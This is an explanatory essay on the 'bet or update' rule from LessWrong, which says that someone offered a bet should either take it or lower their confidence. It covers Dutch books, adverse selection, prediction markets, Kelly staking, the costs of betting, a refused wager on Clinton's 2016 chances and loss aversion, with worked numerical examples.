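# "Bet or update": when refusing a wager should change your mind

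## What the rule says and where it came from

"Bet or update" is the norm that anyone offered a bet must either accept it or change their beliefs until the bet no longer looks profitable. The user cousin_it proposed it on 7 June 2017 on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. The forum's reference page *Betting* lists the post as "Bet or update: fixing the will-to-wager assumption". Zvi Mowshowitz, a former professional gambler who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, has written separately about when betting goes well or badly.

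### Credences and odds

A credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim. Suppose Ana's credence in rain tomorrow is 70%, and Ben offers her a bet in which he pays her $40 if it rains and she pays him $60 if it stays dry. Her expected gain is 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = $10, so the bet is good by her own estimate. At a credence of 60%, the bet's break-even probability, her expected gain would be zero. The break-even probability depends only on the odds. Someone who risks L to win W breaks even at L / (L + W), which here is 60 / 100. For odds of 3 to 1 on a candidate, it is 75%.

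Under "bet or update", Ana may refuse Ben's bet only if her credence in rain is 60% or lower after she hears his offer. Updating means changing a credence in response to evidence, and Ben's wish to bet against rain is evidence because he may have seen a better forecast. If his offer lowers Ana's credence from 70% to 55%, she may refuse.

### The assumption the post set out to fix

The older idea required much more of a rational person, who should offer two-sided bets at their own credences and let the other person choose which side to take. cousin_it traced it to Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician who from around 1930 developed a theory of probability as personal degree of belief. If Ana thinks rain is 70% likely, she would have to price a ticket that pays $1 if it rains at 70 cents, and let Ben decide whether to buy it from her or sell it to her.

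The LessWrong user Jack named this the "will-to-wager assumption" in *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, posted no later than December 2010. In Jack's version, someone with credence b in a hypothesis will pay up to $b for a wager that returns $1 if the hypothesis is true, and will sell the same wager at any price down to $b. If Jack's credence in drinking ten eggnogs without passing out is 0.3, Jack will pay up to 30 cents for a wager that returns $1 if that happens.

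The assumption is useful partly because it lets us measure credences, which we can't observe directly, by the prices at which a person trades. Christensen (1996) recounts in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized* that de Finetti and the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who had reached a similar theory independently, even defined degrees of belief by preferences among bets. The assumption also supports a famous argument that credences should obey the laws of probability. Suppose Jack has a credence of 0.3 in finishing the eggnogs and 0.75 in passing out first. A friend sells Jack a ticket on each outcome, for 30 cents and 75 cents, and each ticket pays $1 if its outcome happens. Exactly one ticket pays, so Jack spends $1.05 to get $1 back. Gamblers call a set of bets that loses money whatever happens a Dutch book.

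Another version of the argument applies to updating. Jack thinks the evening's drinks are equally likely to be cider or eggnog, and has a credence of 0.9 in finishing ten drinks if they are cider. But on learning that they are cider, Jack's credence drops to 0.7. A friend who expects this can sell Jack a ticket for 90 cents that pays a dollar if Jack finishes, with a refund if the drinks are eggnog, and buy it back for 70 cents if they are cider. Jack also pays the friend 10 cents for a ticket worth 20 cents if the drinks are cider. Together, these trades lose Jack 10 cents whichever drink is served and whether or not Jack finishes. To avoid this, Jack must respond to learning a fact by adopting the credence Jack already had conditional on that fact. "Bet or update" relies on the same principle, where the fact learned is that someone has offered a bet.

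Jack did not think that anyone should literally bet this way. A bet priced at one's own credence has an expected gain of zero and takes some trouble to make, and a hundred million dollars is probably not a million times as useful as a hundred. Since real people can always decline, Jack suggested treating the wagers as stand-ins for decisions in general, as though an imaginary bookie forced everyone to choose. Christensen weakens the link between credence and betting in a different way, holding that a credence of two-thirds makes a bet at 2 to 1 fair, other things being equal, but does not oblige anyone to risk $200 to win $100.

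cousin_it's objection cuts deeper than either of these, because it holds even for perfectly rational people in a world where betting costs nothing.

### The coin

Ana lends Ben a coin she knows is fair. He flips it, looks at the result and keeps it covered. Her credence in heads is still 50%, as it should be given what she knows. If she now offers him a two-sided bet at even odds, he will take the winning side. She has made no mistake about the coin and her credences obey the laws of probability, but if she bets as the will-to-wager assumption requires, she will lose every time. cousin_it pointed out that the same thing happens in real markets to people who bet their sincere beliefs against better-informed people, a case of what economists call adverse selection.

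In the repaired version, Ben, who has looked at the coin, offers Ana a one-sided bet, meaning she can take only the side he offers. He will pay her $90 if the coin shows tails, and she will pay him $10 if it shows heads. At a credence of 50% she expects to gain 0.5 × 90 − 0.5 × 10, or $40. The bet breaks even when heads is 90% likely, so Ana must either take it or raise her credence in heads from 50% to at least 90%. cousin_it declared the old duty to offer two-sided bets obsolete and replaced it with this one.

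The new duty is much lighter. Ana never has to offer a bet, and she has to explain a refusal only when it means passing up an expected gain. If her probability is exactly the break-even one, the bet is fair and she may accept or refuse it. One reader of the post proposed a different repair, under which a rational person must take one side of any two-sided bet that somebody else offers. The logic is sound, because whatever Ana believes after hearing the offer, there will be at least one side on which she doesn't expect to lose. But people hardly ever make such offers, and they have little reason to.

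Philosophers have a more exact statement of the same condition. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, argue that whether a person should accept a bet on a claim A depends on the credence in A conditional on having the opportunity to bet on it. Leaving aside cases where the act of betting changes the outcome, the test is

price / prize ≤ P(A | opportunity to bet on A).

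Ana's side of the coin bet amounts to paying $10 for a ticket that returns $100 if the coin lands tails, so she should accept if her credence in tails, given that Ben is offering the bet, is at least 10%. This is the same threshold as cousin_it's 90% for heads.

Rabinowicz and Eriksson conclude from this that if the offer shifts Ana's credence, the bet measures the credence she has afterwards, when the purpose was to find out the one she had before. This is a problem for de Finetti's programme but not for the 2017 rule. Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb had argued in 2006 that such cases were harmless, since the later credence is the one she acts on. I think that answer should bother anyone who uses bets to find out what people already believe, but "bet or update" depends only on the later credence.

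They also describe a case that the rule, read literally, gets wrong. A bookie offers a bet on condition that the customer will accept either side, and reveals which side only after the customer has agreed. Suppose Ben does this with the coin he has looked at, and improves the terms so that Ana stands to win $60 or lose $40 whichever side she gets. At a credence of 50%, both sides look profitable. She should still refuse, because Ben will give her the losing one. She learns from his offer that she would lose, but not whether the coin shows heads, so she is right to leave her credence in heads unchanged. The rule is safe as cousin_it stated it, for an offer whose side is known in advance. In other cases, the belief that needs to change may be about the bet and not about the coin.

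### Who had noticed before

The economist Morris (1997), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, collects several statements of the observation behind the coin example, the earliest by the French mathematician Émile Borel in 1924. Borel was thinking of poker, where players tend to believe that an opponent who makes a large bet has a good hand, and so the bet "modifies the judgement which the bet is about". He thought that studying such games might open a new chapter in probability theory.

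Ramsey made a similar point in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He considered offering a bet a fundamentally sound but inexact way to measure a person's belief, and warned that the offer "may inevitably alter" the person's opinion. Rabinowicz and Eriksson quote his comparison to a physicist who introduces an electric charge to measure a field and may disturb the distribution of charge he wants to measure. Ramsey does not mention an opponent with better information in that passage.

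De Finetti did mention one in a footnote that he added in 1964 to his 1937 paper. In the footnote, which Morris quotes, he listed a shortcoming of his definition: people betting against the individual may have better information, or even "know the outcome of the event considered". The example of Ben and the covered coin is such a case. De Finetti remarked that this possibility would lead into game theory, the study of choices that depend on what others choose. Morris also quotes a 1983 textbook by J. A. Hartigan, in which someone announces a 95% chance of rain to a room full of meteorologists, who all rush forward waving money. Hartigan asks whether the speaker would not then modify the probability.

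The insight was not new in 2017, but cousin_it turned it into an obligation. The rule is short enough to say across a table while putting down some cash, which is one of the uses the post recommends.

### The betting norm

By then many of the people who might hear the rule already accepted the betting norm, the expectation that people who state a belief should be ready to stake money on it. Economists had argued about the norm on their blogs. Alex Tabarrok argued for it in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012). Nate Silver, an election forecaster then writing for the *New York Times*, had offered to bet one of his critics that Barack Obama would win re-election. The paper's public editor, Margaret Sullivan, had objected that the offer helped people who wanted to portray Silver as a partisan. Tabarrok replied that a bet could prove he was not one, because his model put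 the odds on Obama at between 3 and 4 to 1, and at those odds he should be willing to take either side.

The "tax" in Tabarrok's title is the expected loss from betting at odds that overstate your confidence. Suppose a commentator announces a 90% chance of something and stakes $90 to win $10 on it. The commentator can expect to break even if the announcement is sincere, but to lose $40 if they privately think the chance is 50%. This is why Tabarrok treats willingness to bet as a signal of honest belief.

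But offering to take either side is what the will-to-wager assumption requires, and it would expose Silver, like Ana, to anyone who had seen better polls. Tabarrok suggested tossing a coin for the side, or having the newspaper bet part of Silver's salary on a side chosen at random and hidden from him until after the election. Random choice stops an informed opponent from picking the winner, but it also removes the tax on bluffing. When each side is equally likely to be assigned, everyone's expected gain at any fixed odds is zero, including the bluffer's, because one side's average gain is the other's average loss. A bluffer can expect to lose money only if the opponent can choose what to bet on, and an opponent who can choose can also take money from an honest person who knows less.

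Bryan Caplan cared more about how betting affects public argument. In a July 2013 post on Econlib, he described the norm as clearly separating serious thinkers, who measure their words, from frivolous ones, who exaggerate and then claim that events have proved them right. He argued that frivolous thinkers far outnumber serious ones, and that demanding bets encourages them to be quiet so that the serious ones can hear each other. By January 2016 his view had hardened, and he wrote on Econlib, "Now I think people who don't bet are knaves." One reader replied that a young science may not yet have concepts precise enough to produce claims people can bet on.

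Tyler Cowen, who writes Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, had a related worry that a duty to bet would become "a tax upon ideas". He also suggested that people's investment portfolios are their real bets. Caplan quotes both remarks in Econlib's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* and replies to the second that a portfolio bundles too much together. Someone who holds an index fund is betting at once on economic policy, the resilience of the economy and the price of risk, and only so far as these affect shares. He adds in Bet On It's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* that nobody can tell what a stranger believes from their portfolio.

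A single bet can also mislead people about what the bettor believes. Tabarrok later conceded in *Bets and Beliefs*, on Marginal Revolution, that bets reveal beliefs "usually but not necessarily". His example was the economist Noah Smith, who had made bets with two people and arranged them so that he could not lose. Each opponent thought him an idiot, and neither bet showed what he believed.

Caplan first responded to the "tax upon ideas" by saying that the tax falls on false ideas. Then he admitted that it also falls on thinking out loud, and finally he narrowed this to thinking out loud and refusing to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism. This is very close to "bet or update", and much kinder than the slogan about knaves, because a person who suggests an idea, is offered a bet and backs down owes nothing. LessWrong now gives cousin_it's rule as the argument for betting,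 though its page says only that one should "generally" follow it, and the exceptions it lists include doubt about whether the other side will honour the bet.

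## What an offer to bet tells you

Ben's offer on the covered coin settled the matter because Ana knew he had looked. Usually she won't know. Suppose he offers the same terms, where he pays her $90 if the coin shows tails and she pays him $10 if it shows heads, and she thinks he has peeked with probability q. If he has peeked, he makes the offer only when he saw heads; otherwise he makes it however the coin landed.

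### How far to update

When the coin shows heads, Ben is certain to make the offer. When it shows tails, he makes it only if he hasn't peeked, which has probability 1 − q. Heads and tails started out equally likely, so

P(heads | offer) = 1 / (1 + (1 − q)) = 1 / (2 − q).

If Ana thinks there's a 50% chance that Ben peeked (q = 1/2), her credence in heads should rise from 50% to two-thirds. Her expected gain falls from $40 to 1/3 × 90 − 2/3 × 10, or about $23, so she should still take the bet. She should update first and then use her new credence to decide whether to bet, although the slogan makes the two sound like alternatives. She should refuse only if heads is more than 90% likely, which requires q to be above 8/9.

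At even odds, she needs far less suspicion to refuse. If each of them risks $10, the break-even probability is 50%, so she loses on average for any q above zero. If there is a 1% chance that Ben peeked, the probability of heads is 50.25% and her expected loss is about 5 cents. She would learn more if he said nothing, because in this setup he keeps quiet only after seeing tails.

This calculation assumes that Ben would always make the offer if he hadn't looked at the coin. That assumption is weak, because someone who offers 9 to 1 against a fair coin without looking expects to lose $40, and few people would do that. Suppose Ben would do it only one time in ten. With q still at 0.5, Ana's credence in heads should go up to 92%, and she should refuse, as she should whenever that chance is below one in eight. A very generous offer is therefore a warning in itself, and Ana has to consider why Ben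 might make it without knowing the answer. He might be drunk, for example, or want to teach her something about betting.

The size of the stake matters too. Rischel (2019), in *Bets and updating*, imagines that a stranger offers you a bet on the eve of an election you consider a toss-up. He will pay you $20 if one candidate wins, and you will pay him $10 if the other does, so you expect to gain $5. Rischel then asks whether you should accept if the bet is for $10,000 instead, and suggests that someone who offers a large bet probably has a fair amount of information. But a person who adopts the odds of anyone offering a five-cent bet will be, in Rischel's words, "very easy to fool (although hard to exploit by betting)".

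### Offers that mislead

An offer to bet on a claim can make you more confident of it and still be worth refusing. A comment under Abram Demski's *Kelly Bet or Update?* (2020) gives an example. A pot of gold is behind one of a million doors. The host takes the winning door and two others at random, picks one of the three by lot, and offers you a one-dollar bet at even odds that the gold is behind it. Your credence in that door should rise from one in a million to one in three. You should still refuse, because you would lose a dollar two times out of three.

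One reader objected that "bet or update" assumes you can choose which side to bet on, and said he would bet against the door. cousin_it, who wrote the rule, replied that it doesn't assume this. A one-sided bet on the door is unprofitable both before and after the host points, so the rule doesn't require you to bet or update.

Another reader treated the host's pointing and his offer as separate pieces of evidence. In the puzzle, the host would have offered the bet on any door he picked. If he instead offers bets only when he knows you will lose, your credence should rise to one in three when he points and then drop to almost zero when he offers the bet. You refuse either way, so an observer couldn't tell from your refusal which credence you ended up with.

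Rischel's hard case is a stronger objection to the rule. Two superintelligences, Omega and Omicron, can predict both the election and your response to any offer. Omega mainly wants your money, so it searches for a bet that you will accept and lose. Omicron mainly wants you to think that the actual result is extremely unlikely, so it searches for a bet that you will refuse while updating strongly in the wrong direction. One of them offers you a bet. If you tend to accept, it is probably Omega, and you will lose. If you tend to refuse and update, it is probably Omicron, and you will end up further from the truth. Rischel concludes that you would believe the bet is probably extremely good but not want to take it, which "bet or update" forbids.

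The trouble is that Omega and Omicron choose their offers by predicting the reply, so how you respond affects what their offers are evidence of. Ana can calculate what Ben's offer means because he would have made it whatever she was going to reply. One reader pointed out that good enough predictors would never approach a person who neither accepts nor updates, since they couldn't gain anything. That policy works well against superintelligences who want to cheat you, but badly against ordinary people, who can't predict you nearly so well and sometimes know something useful.

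Ordinary people can still play Omicron's trick in a small way, by offering a bet they expect you to refuse, hoping the offer will shift your opinion. The best defence is to accept often enough that the trick costs them money. Bookmakers do something like this with customers who may be better informed than they are. Gwern, a writer and researcher who commented on Rischel's post, described a "cat-and-mouse" game between bookmakers and betting syndicates. The bookmakers worry about losing money to the syndicates, but they also want to see the syndicates' bets so they can correct their odds. So they limit these customers to small bets and then move the odds, accepting small losses in exchange for the information.

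One of cousin_it's readers suggested an alternative duty, to take one side of any two-sided bet, but Ben could still set a trap when Ana gets to choose the side. After seeing heads, he could price a $1 ticket on heads at 60 cents and one on tails at 40 cents, hoping that Ana will still think the coin is fair and buy the cheaper ticket. She would have to guess why he chose those prices.

As cousin_it replied, nobody has an incentive to offer two-sided bets. People do offer one-sided bets, which give you free information if the other person knows more than you and free money if they know less. Bets against nature aren't two-sided either. A roulette player, for example, can decline to play but can't take the casino's side and collect its edge.

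### Hidden information in markets

*Prediction Markets* (Mowshowitz, 2018) describes how adverse selection affects a market with many traders. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens, so they can read the price as a probability. Mowshowitz grants that insiders' trades should push the price towards the truth, but says the problem is what everyone else does. When he sees a price that looks wrong, he starts by assuming that "there is something I don't know", and he walks away.

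In one of his gambling examples, people could bet on who would win the first season of the television show *Survivor* until the production crew found out about the market, and "then there was no market". When there is serious doubt about a player's injury, betting on the game dries up until the news comes out, then recovers whether the news is good or bad. People may also avoid betting against someone who has a large part in deciding the outcome. Some traders look for the bet that seems right to a naive person and make the opposite one. In his experience, important information that other traders might have is "an outright veto on the market", unless a great many people have some other reason to trade. This is a professional's testimony rather than a measurement, but he was describing decisions that he and his competitors had made with their own money.

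Pushed to the limit, this kind of suspicion would end trade altogether. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that, under certain conditions, people who receive private information can never agree to trade because of it. Morris, in *Trade and Information*, a set of lecture slides, lists four conditions for a version of this "no-trade theorem":

- The traders are risk-averse or indifferent to risk, so nobody pays for the thrill of gambling.
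- Before the private information arrives, they have no trades left to make that would benefit one of them without hurting another.
- They agree on how to interpret the information, meaning how likely each signal would be in each possible state of the world.
- It is common knowledge that everyone finds the proposed trade at least as good as no trade. Everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

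It follows that every trader is indifferent between trading and not trading.

Suppose Ana and Ben start with the same credences and care only about expected money. Averaged over all the situations in which both would accept a certain bet, neither can expect to lose. But whatever one gains the other loses, so both must expect to break even on average. If they followed "bet or update" perfectly, they would never make a bet that either expected to profit from, because they would update first.

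The theorem has less force against a bet between two friends who disagree about an election. Its conditions allow them to start with different credences, but the second condition requires that they have already made every bet those differences make attractive. If they haven't, a bet could still appeal to both of them. The theorem rules out a further bet prompted only by one of them learning something in private.

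Real markets break the conditions in many ways, and Mowshowitz explains trade largely by listing them. An airline will accept a slightly bad price on oil to protect itself against a worse one. Fans bet on their team out of loyalty, and gamblers bet because they enjoy it. Donors sometimes subsidise a market to see the probabilities it produces. Some people wrongly think they know something. Mowshowitz calls the people who supply the profits "suckers", and repeats the poker players' warning that anyone who can't spot the sucker in their first half hour at the table is the sucker.

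For this reason, he thinks traders need to be able to explain why a trade is good and why the opportunity exists, including what others have missed or got wrong. Traders have to ask about a crowd what Ana had to ask about Ben. This test is demanding because a price that looks foolish can be sensible.

Mowshowitz gives the example of a market on whether Ether, a cryptocurrency, would end 2018 above $500. When he wrote, Ether cost $480 and the market price implied a 74% chance, which seems too high but could have been fair because people placed and collected these bets in Ether. Suppose that the true chance was 50%, and that Ether would be worth $720 on average if it ended above $500 and $240 if it didn't. A winning "yes" ticket would then pay in coins worth three times as much as those from a winning "no" ticket, so the fair price of a "yes" ticket, in Ether, would be 720 / (720 + 240), or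 75%. Someone who bet "no" because the crowd seemed too optimistic would have mistaken the effect of being paid in Ether for optimism. Mowshowitz thought that this made it a great choice for a big first market, since so many people could persuade themselves that they had spotted someone else's error.

Recent insider-trading cases show that people don't always refuse a bet when they should. In the Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (2026), prosecutors allege that Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, used confidential company data to bet on Polymarket, a large prediction market, between October and December 2025. They say he risked about $2.75 million and made about $1.2 million. Fortune (2026) reports that the complaint accuses him of betting that the musician d4vd would be the most-searched person of the year even when the market put the probability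 near zero. In September, his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

Someone who sells a ticket that pays $1 for one cent risks 99 cents to gain one, though whoever sold those tickets may have thought they were collecting free money. If just one in fifty buyers is an insider, the ticket is worth at least two cents on average, and the seller loses money on average. Ana could tolerate a high chance that Ben had peeked because his terms were so generous, but a person who sells long shots for pennies can tolerate almost no chance that a buyer has inside information.

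In a similar case, OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information in connection with prediction markets, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, which relays a February 2026 report by Wired. The data firm Unusual Whales had flagged 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI's launches and other company news. Before OpenAI released its web browser, 13 new accounts, all opened within 40 hours of the announcement, bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date. This doesn't prove who owned the accounts, but a trader doesn't need proof to refuse a bet. A stranger with a new account who wants to stake thousands of dollars on a company's launch date quite likely has inside information.

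These markets survived, which counts against a literal veto. Enough people bet on Google's internal data that one account could risk millions of dollars. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, had praised the "financial incentive to divulge information to the market". In a market without subsidies, the other traders pay for that incentive. Mowshowitz's exception for markets where people have plenty of other reasons to trade may cover these cases, and so may his remark about people who wrongly think they know something.

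### How much to stake

"Bet or update" doesn't say how large the bet should be. A person could announce a credence of 90%, accept a one-dollar bet at even odds and satisfy the rule. Demski considers this close to not betting at all, and proposes "Kelly bet or update" as a stricter norm. The Kelly criterion is a formula for the share of your betting money, or bankroll, that you should stake if you want it to grow as fast as possible over a long series of bets. With credence p and a market probability m, the share is

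(p − m) / (1 − m).

The market probability here is also the bet's break-even probability. The formula measures how far your credence is along the range from break-even to certainty, so the stake rises from nothing if you agree with the market to your whole bankroll if you are certain. If your credence is 70% and the market is at 50%, you are 20 points along a 50-point range, and the formula gives a stake of 40% of your bankroll.

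Most people find betting the full Kelly amount reckless, and many investors stake only a fixed fraction of it. Demski first thought that doubts about one's own judgement couldn't justify staking less. Suppose you have a mathematical model of a horse race and think there is a 10% chance that you made a mistake in it. If you guard against the worst by cutting all its probabilities by a tenth, a 55% chance becomes 49.5%, and a bet at even odds is no longer worth taking. Staking a fraction of the Kelly amount would only make that bet smaller.

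A reader, Liam Donovan, suggested a better way to represent the doubt by assuming that if your model is wrong, the market is right. If your own view gets weight w and the market's view gets the rest, your blended credence is wp + (1 − w)m. This exceeds m by w(p − m), so the formula now gives exactly w times the original stake. Someone who bets a quarter of the Kelly amount acts as if their own view deserves a quarter of the weight. In the example, the blended credence is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.55, and the stake falls from 40% to 10%.

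Demski accepted this but saw that it is awkward for cautious bettors. Someone who says 70% but bets as if the probability were 55% should either admit to having updated or find another reason for the small stake. Demski asks whether such people really give their own judgement only 25% weight or just dislike losing.

The Kelly formula also assumes that bets come one after another and don't all fail together, and one reader pointed out that real bets can break both assumptions. Another added that most bets a person considers come from someone who has thought about them more, so betting well below the Kelly amount may be a sensible habit. Demski found it too risky to apply the formula to savings, and suggested setting aside a betting fund of perhaps $100 and never topping it up, so that if you lose most of it, you have to win it back by betting well.

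Ana can use the same formula on Ben's coin. His terms break even for her if tails is 10% likely. At her original credence of 50%, she should stake 44% of her bankroll. Allowing for an even chance that he peeked lowers her credence in tails to one-third and her stake to 26%, the same as if she had given her original view a weight of 58%. She can trace that 58% to her estimate of what Ben knew. Most people who bet a quarter of the Kelly amount couldn't trace their 25% to a similar estimate.

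## How much a refusal reveals

So far, betting has been free and effortless for Ana, and Ben has always paid when he lost. If she refuses a bet under those conditions, her credence must be at or below the break-even probability. But real bets take time and trouble, and some losers don't pay, so Ana can turn down a bet that looks profitable on paper and still believe exactly what she said.

### Costs and doubtful payment

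Suppose Ana stands to win G or lose L. She thinks there is a chance c that Ben will pay if he loses, so the counterparty risk is 1 − c. Her transaction costs, which she bears whether she wins or loses, come to k. If her credence in winning is p, her expected gain is cpG − (1 − p)L − k, which is positive only if

p > (L + k) / (cG + L).

Suppose c is 0.9 and k is $5. To accept an even bet of $100, Ana needs a credence above 105/190, or about 55%. To accept an even bet of $10, she needs one above 15/19, or about 79%. If she refuses to bet $10 either on rain or against it, Ben learns only that her credence in rain is between 21% and 79%. He would learn nothing from her refusing an even bet of $5, because she should refuse it even if she were certain of winning. She would be spending $5 worth of effort to collect $4.50 on average.

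A larger stake makes the fixed cost less important but doesn't reduce the risk of non-payment. However much they bet at even odds, Ana needs a credence of at least 1 / (1 + c), or about 53%, and Ben may be more tempted to walk away from a large debt than a small one. A refusal reveals more when the terms are lopsided in Ana's favor. On Ben's coin, where she could win $90 or lose $10, the fixed cost and the risk of non-payment raise the credence in tails that she needs from 10% to only 16%. If she refuses, she must still think heads is at least about 84% likely.

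Taxes on winnings have the same effect as a lower c. The LessWrong post *Prediction markets and Taxes* gives the example of someone at the US Mint who knows that a coin is fair, and who would owe a third of any winnings in tax, with no relief for losses. At even odds, this person would need a 60% chance of winning to break even. Under the same tax rules, if a market puts an event at 63%, nobody with a credence between 53% and 72% can expect to profit by trading, so someone who says 55% has a good reason not to bet.

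### Terms, delay and bets that never settle

Besides limited hidden information, Mowshowitz's 2018 essay lists several practical conditions for a successful prediction market. The terms must cover every possible outcome, traders must be confident they will be paid, and the market should be likely to resolve and should pay out quickly. He was writing about markets that need to attract many traders, so applying his conditions to a private wager is an inference. Two friends can settle an unclear case by goodwill, which a market can't rely on, but a person deciding whether to accept a bet still faces the same problems on a smaller scale.

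One of the first markets on Augur, a prediction market built on cryptocurrency, asked whether England would defeat Croatia in the World Cup. Mowshowitz saw at once that the wording was bad, because it left unclear whether a win in extra time or on penalties would count. Bookmakers generally count only regulation time, so they would have called such a match a draw and paid out on "no". A fan who was sure that England would go through might sensibly have refused the bet.

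Exact terms can also make a bet a poor test of the belief behind it. Caplan had bet that Britain would not leave the European Union before 2020. After it voted to leave, Caplan (2016) insisted that he would pay only when it officially left, and that he would expect his money if it was still a member on 1 January 2020. Britain left 30 days after that date. Anyone who bet against him therefore lost, even if they had foreseen Brexit, and those who refused because the deadline looked tight were right to refuse.

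Mowshowitz says that bets with people who might not pay "require huge edges" and are for professionals only. He also reports that people usually bet about a tenth as much on how many games a team will win in a season, which takes longer to settle, as on a single game.

The cost of delay is easy to calculate. Suppose Ana and Ben each hand $100 to a friend, who will give it all to the winner in five years, and Ana could have earned 5% a year on hers. Her $100 would have grown to about $128, while the bet returns $200 if she wins and nothing if she loses. To expect more from the bet, she needs a credence above 128/200, or about 64%. If the bet lasted any longer than a little more than 14 years, her $100 would more than double without it, so she should refuse even if she were certain to win.

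A reader of Econlib's *I’m a libertarian and a betting man* (2015) suggested putting both stakes into an investment that matures when the bet ends. The winner then also collects the growth, and the break-even probability returns to 50%. Ana and Ben could instead leave payment until the bet ends, which delays the gain and the loss equally, but each would have to trust the other to pay after five years.

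Mowshowitz's example of a bet that may never resolve comes from baseball. He used to bet on whether the home teams or the away teams would score more runs in total on a given day. Other bettors relied on crude rules of thumb, so he often had a large profit locked in. But if rain stopped a single game, the bookmaker cancelled every bet. He got his money back within a day, but whenever he thought of looking at the odds, he would ask himself, "are you sure you want to bother?" He kept betting, though only when his edge was large.

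The formula can include this too. If a bet has a chance r of resolving and otherwise returns the stakes, Ana bears the cost k whether or not it resolves, so her cost per resolved bet is k / r. Suppose an even $100 bet depends on a condition with a 10% chance of being met. Her $5 of trouble then counts as $50, and the credence she needs rises from 55% to 79%, the same as for the $10 bet.

### The Clinton wager

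One comment on the 2017 post describes an actual refusal. A man had said on the blog Overcoming Bias that Hillary Clinton had a 99% chance of winning the 2016 election. The commenter offered to pay him $10 if she won, if he would pay $1,000 if Donald Trump won. He refused, saying he had no motive to bet at his break-even point. The commenter lowered the $1,000 to $500, and the man refused again. The commenter thought this obviously meant that the man had realised his odds were absurd and had updated.

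The man was right about the $1,000 bet. It breaks even at 1,000/1,010, or 99.01%, so at a credence of 99% he would lose 10 cents on average. The $500 bet breaks even at 500/510, or 98.04%, and he could expect to gain 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = $4.90. If betting were no trouble, he would have had to accept it or lower his credence by about a percentage point. But if he would pay $5 to avoid the trouble of arranging the bet and collecting, he would again be 10 cents worse off on average. His refusal was therefore consistent with a credence of 99%, but it would also have been consistent with one of 60%.

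He could also have found a much better price elsewhere, as another commenter pointed out. The day before the election, Murray's *The Odds on Clinton, Trump* (2016) reported that betting sites put Clinton's chances at more than 80%. The prediction market PredictIt put Trump's chances at 25–30% that November, according to Decision Science News' *4:1 longshot Trump wins election*. It charged a 5% processing fee and took 10% of winnings, according to Kiplinger's *Gamblers Are Surprisingly Accurate at Picking the Next President*. At 75 cents for a ticket paying $1, a winning $500 bet on Clinton would have made about $125 after fees, so a man who was 99% sure she would win had no reason to risk the same $500 to make $10.

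But this explanation suggests he should have been betting on PredictIt, and the commenter doesn't say whether he was. Even if he was, the bet would show only that his credence was higher than the market price. The size of his stake would be better evidence of how confident he was. With the market at 75%, someone following the Kelly formula would stake 96% of their bankroll if their credence was 99%, and 40% if it was 85%. PredictIt's limit of $850 per contract would have hidden much of that difference, though a writer at Decision Science News got around the limit by betting both on Clinton and against the Republicans, for a total of $1,649.37.

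Perhaps he didn't have $500 to lose. By the Kelly formula, a stake of $500 on these terms suits a bankroll of about $1,000. Another commenter argued that a man could rationally refuse if losing meant he had to borrow the $500 at an extra cost of $300. The argument holds for some credences but not for 99%, because he would still expect to gain 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 800 = $1.90. cousin_it answered that the loser could pay within one to three months, which should keep the cost of borrowing small.

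He may have overstated his belief. The Princeton Election Consortium's model and PollyVote, which averages many forecasts, both gave Clinton 99%, so he could have repeated the figure sincerely without asking how often such models are wrong. Immanuel Kant, in a passage quoted by Gwern, describes a confident man who is "persuaded enough for one ducat but not for ten". The man notices for the first time that he might be mistaken when he faces the larger bet.

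I think he probably was exaggerating, but mostly because 99% was so far above the market price, and his refusal adds little evidence. Suppose there was an even chance beforehand that he was exaggerating, that an exaggerator would always refuse the $500 bet, and that a sincere man would refuse it 80% of the time because betting is a hassle and he could get better prices elsewhere. His refusal then raises the probability that he was exaggerating from 50% to only 56%.

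We would learn more from a counteroffer. One commenter said that a man without $500 should have proposed a bet he could afford, such as risking $50 to win $1, since he ought to be eager for the "free money". At a credence of 99%, his expected gain from that bet would be only 49 cents. He would have done better to ask for different odds. If he had offered to risk $500 to win $50, his expected gain would have been $44.50, enough to justify a fair amount of trouble. Someone who privately thought Clinton's chances were 80% would expect to lose $60 on the same terms. People who believe what they say can usually name a bet they would take, so failing to name one when invited is better evidence of exaggeration than refusing somebody else's terms.

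### Risk aversion

Several readers of the 2017 post objected that a person can refuse a favourable bet because they dislike risk. On the standard account of risk aversion, each extra dollar is worth a little less to you than the one before, so losing $100 hurts more than winning $100 helps. cousin_it replied that this account can't justify refusing bets of about $100, because anyone that cautious over small sums would have to be absurdly cautious over large ones.

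*Risk aversion does not explain people's betting behaviours*, the post cousin_it cited, illustrates an argument by the economist Matthew Rabin. In its example, Neville would refuse a coin flip to gain $55 or lose $50 at any level of wealth below $20,000. The $55 he might gain must then be worth no more to him than the $50 he might lose. Each extra dollar is worth less to him as he gets richer, so a dollar at the top of the $105 range between losing and winning is worth at most 10/11 of a dollar at the bottom. After 47 steps of $105 up from $15,000, a dollar near $20,000 is worth only about 1% of what a dollar is worth to him at $15,000. With $15,000, Neville would therefore have to refuse an even chance of losing $1,500 or gaining $150,000, which hardly anyone would do.

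So the declining value of money is a poor excuse for refusing a small bet. cousin_it thinks most people who use it are showing loss aversion, minding a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, and calls this irrational. But if people don't accept the bets they ought to, we can't infer their credences by assuming they do. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021) point out in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* that people often decline even very small bets at better than fair odds. If Ana minds losses twice as much as she enjoys gains, she won't take an even bet unless her credence is above two-thirds. When she refuses both sides, her credence could be anywhere from one-third to two-thirds, even if betting costs her nothing.

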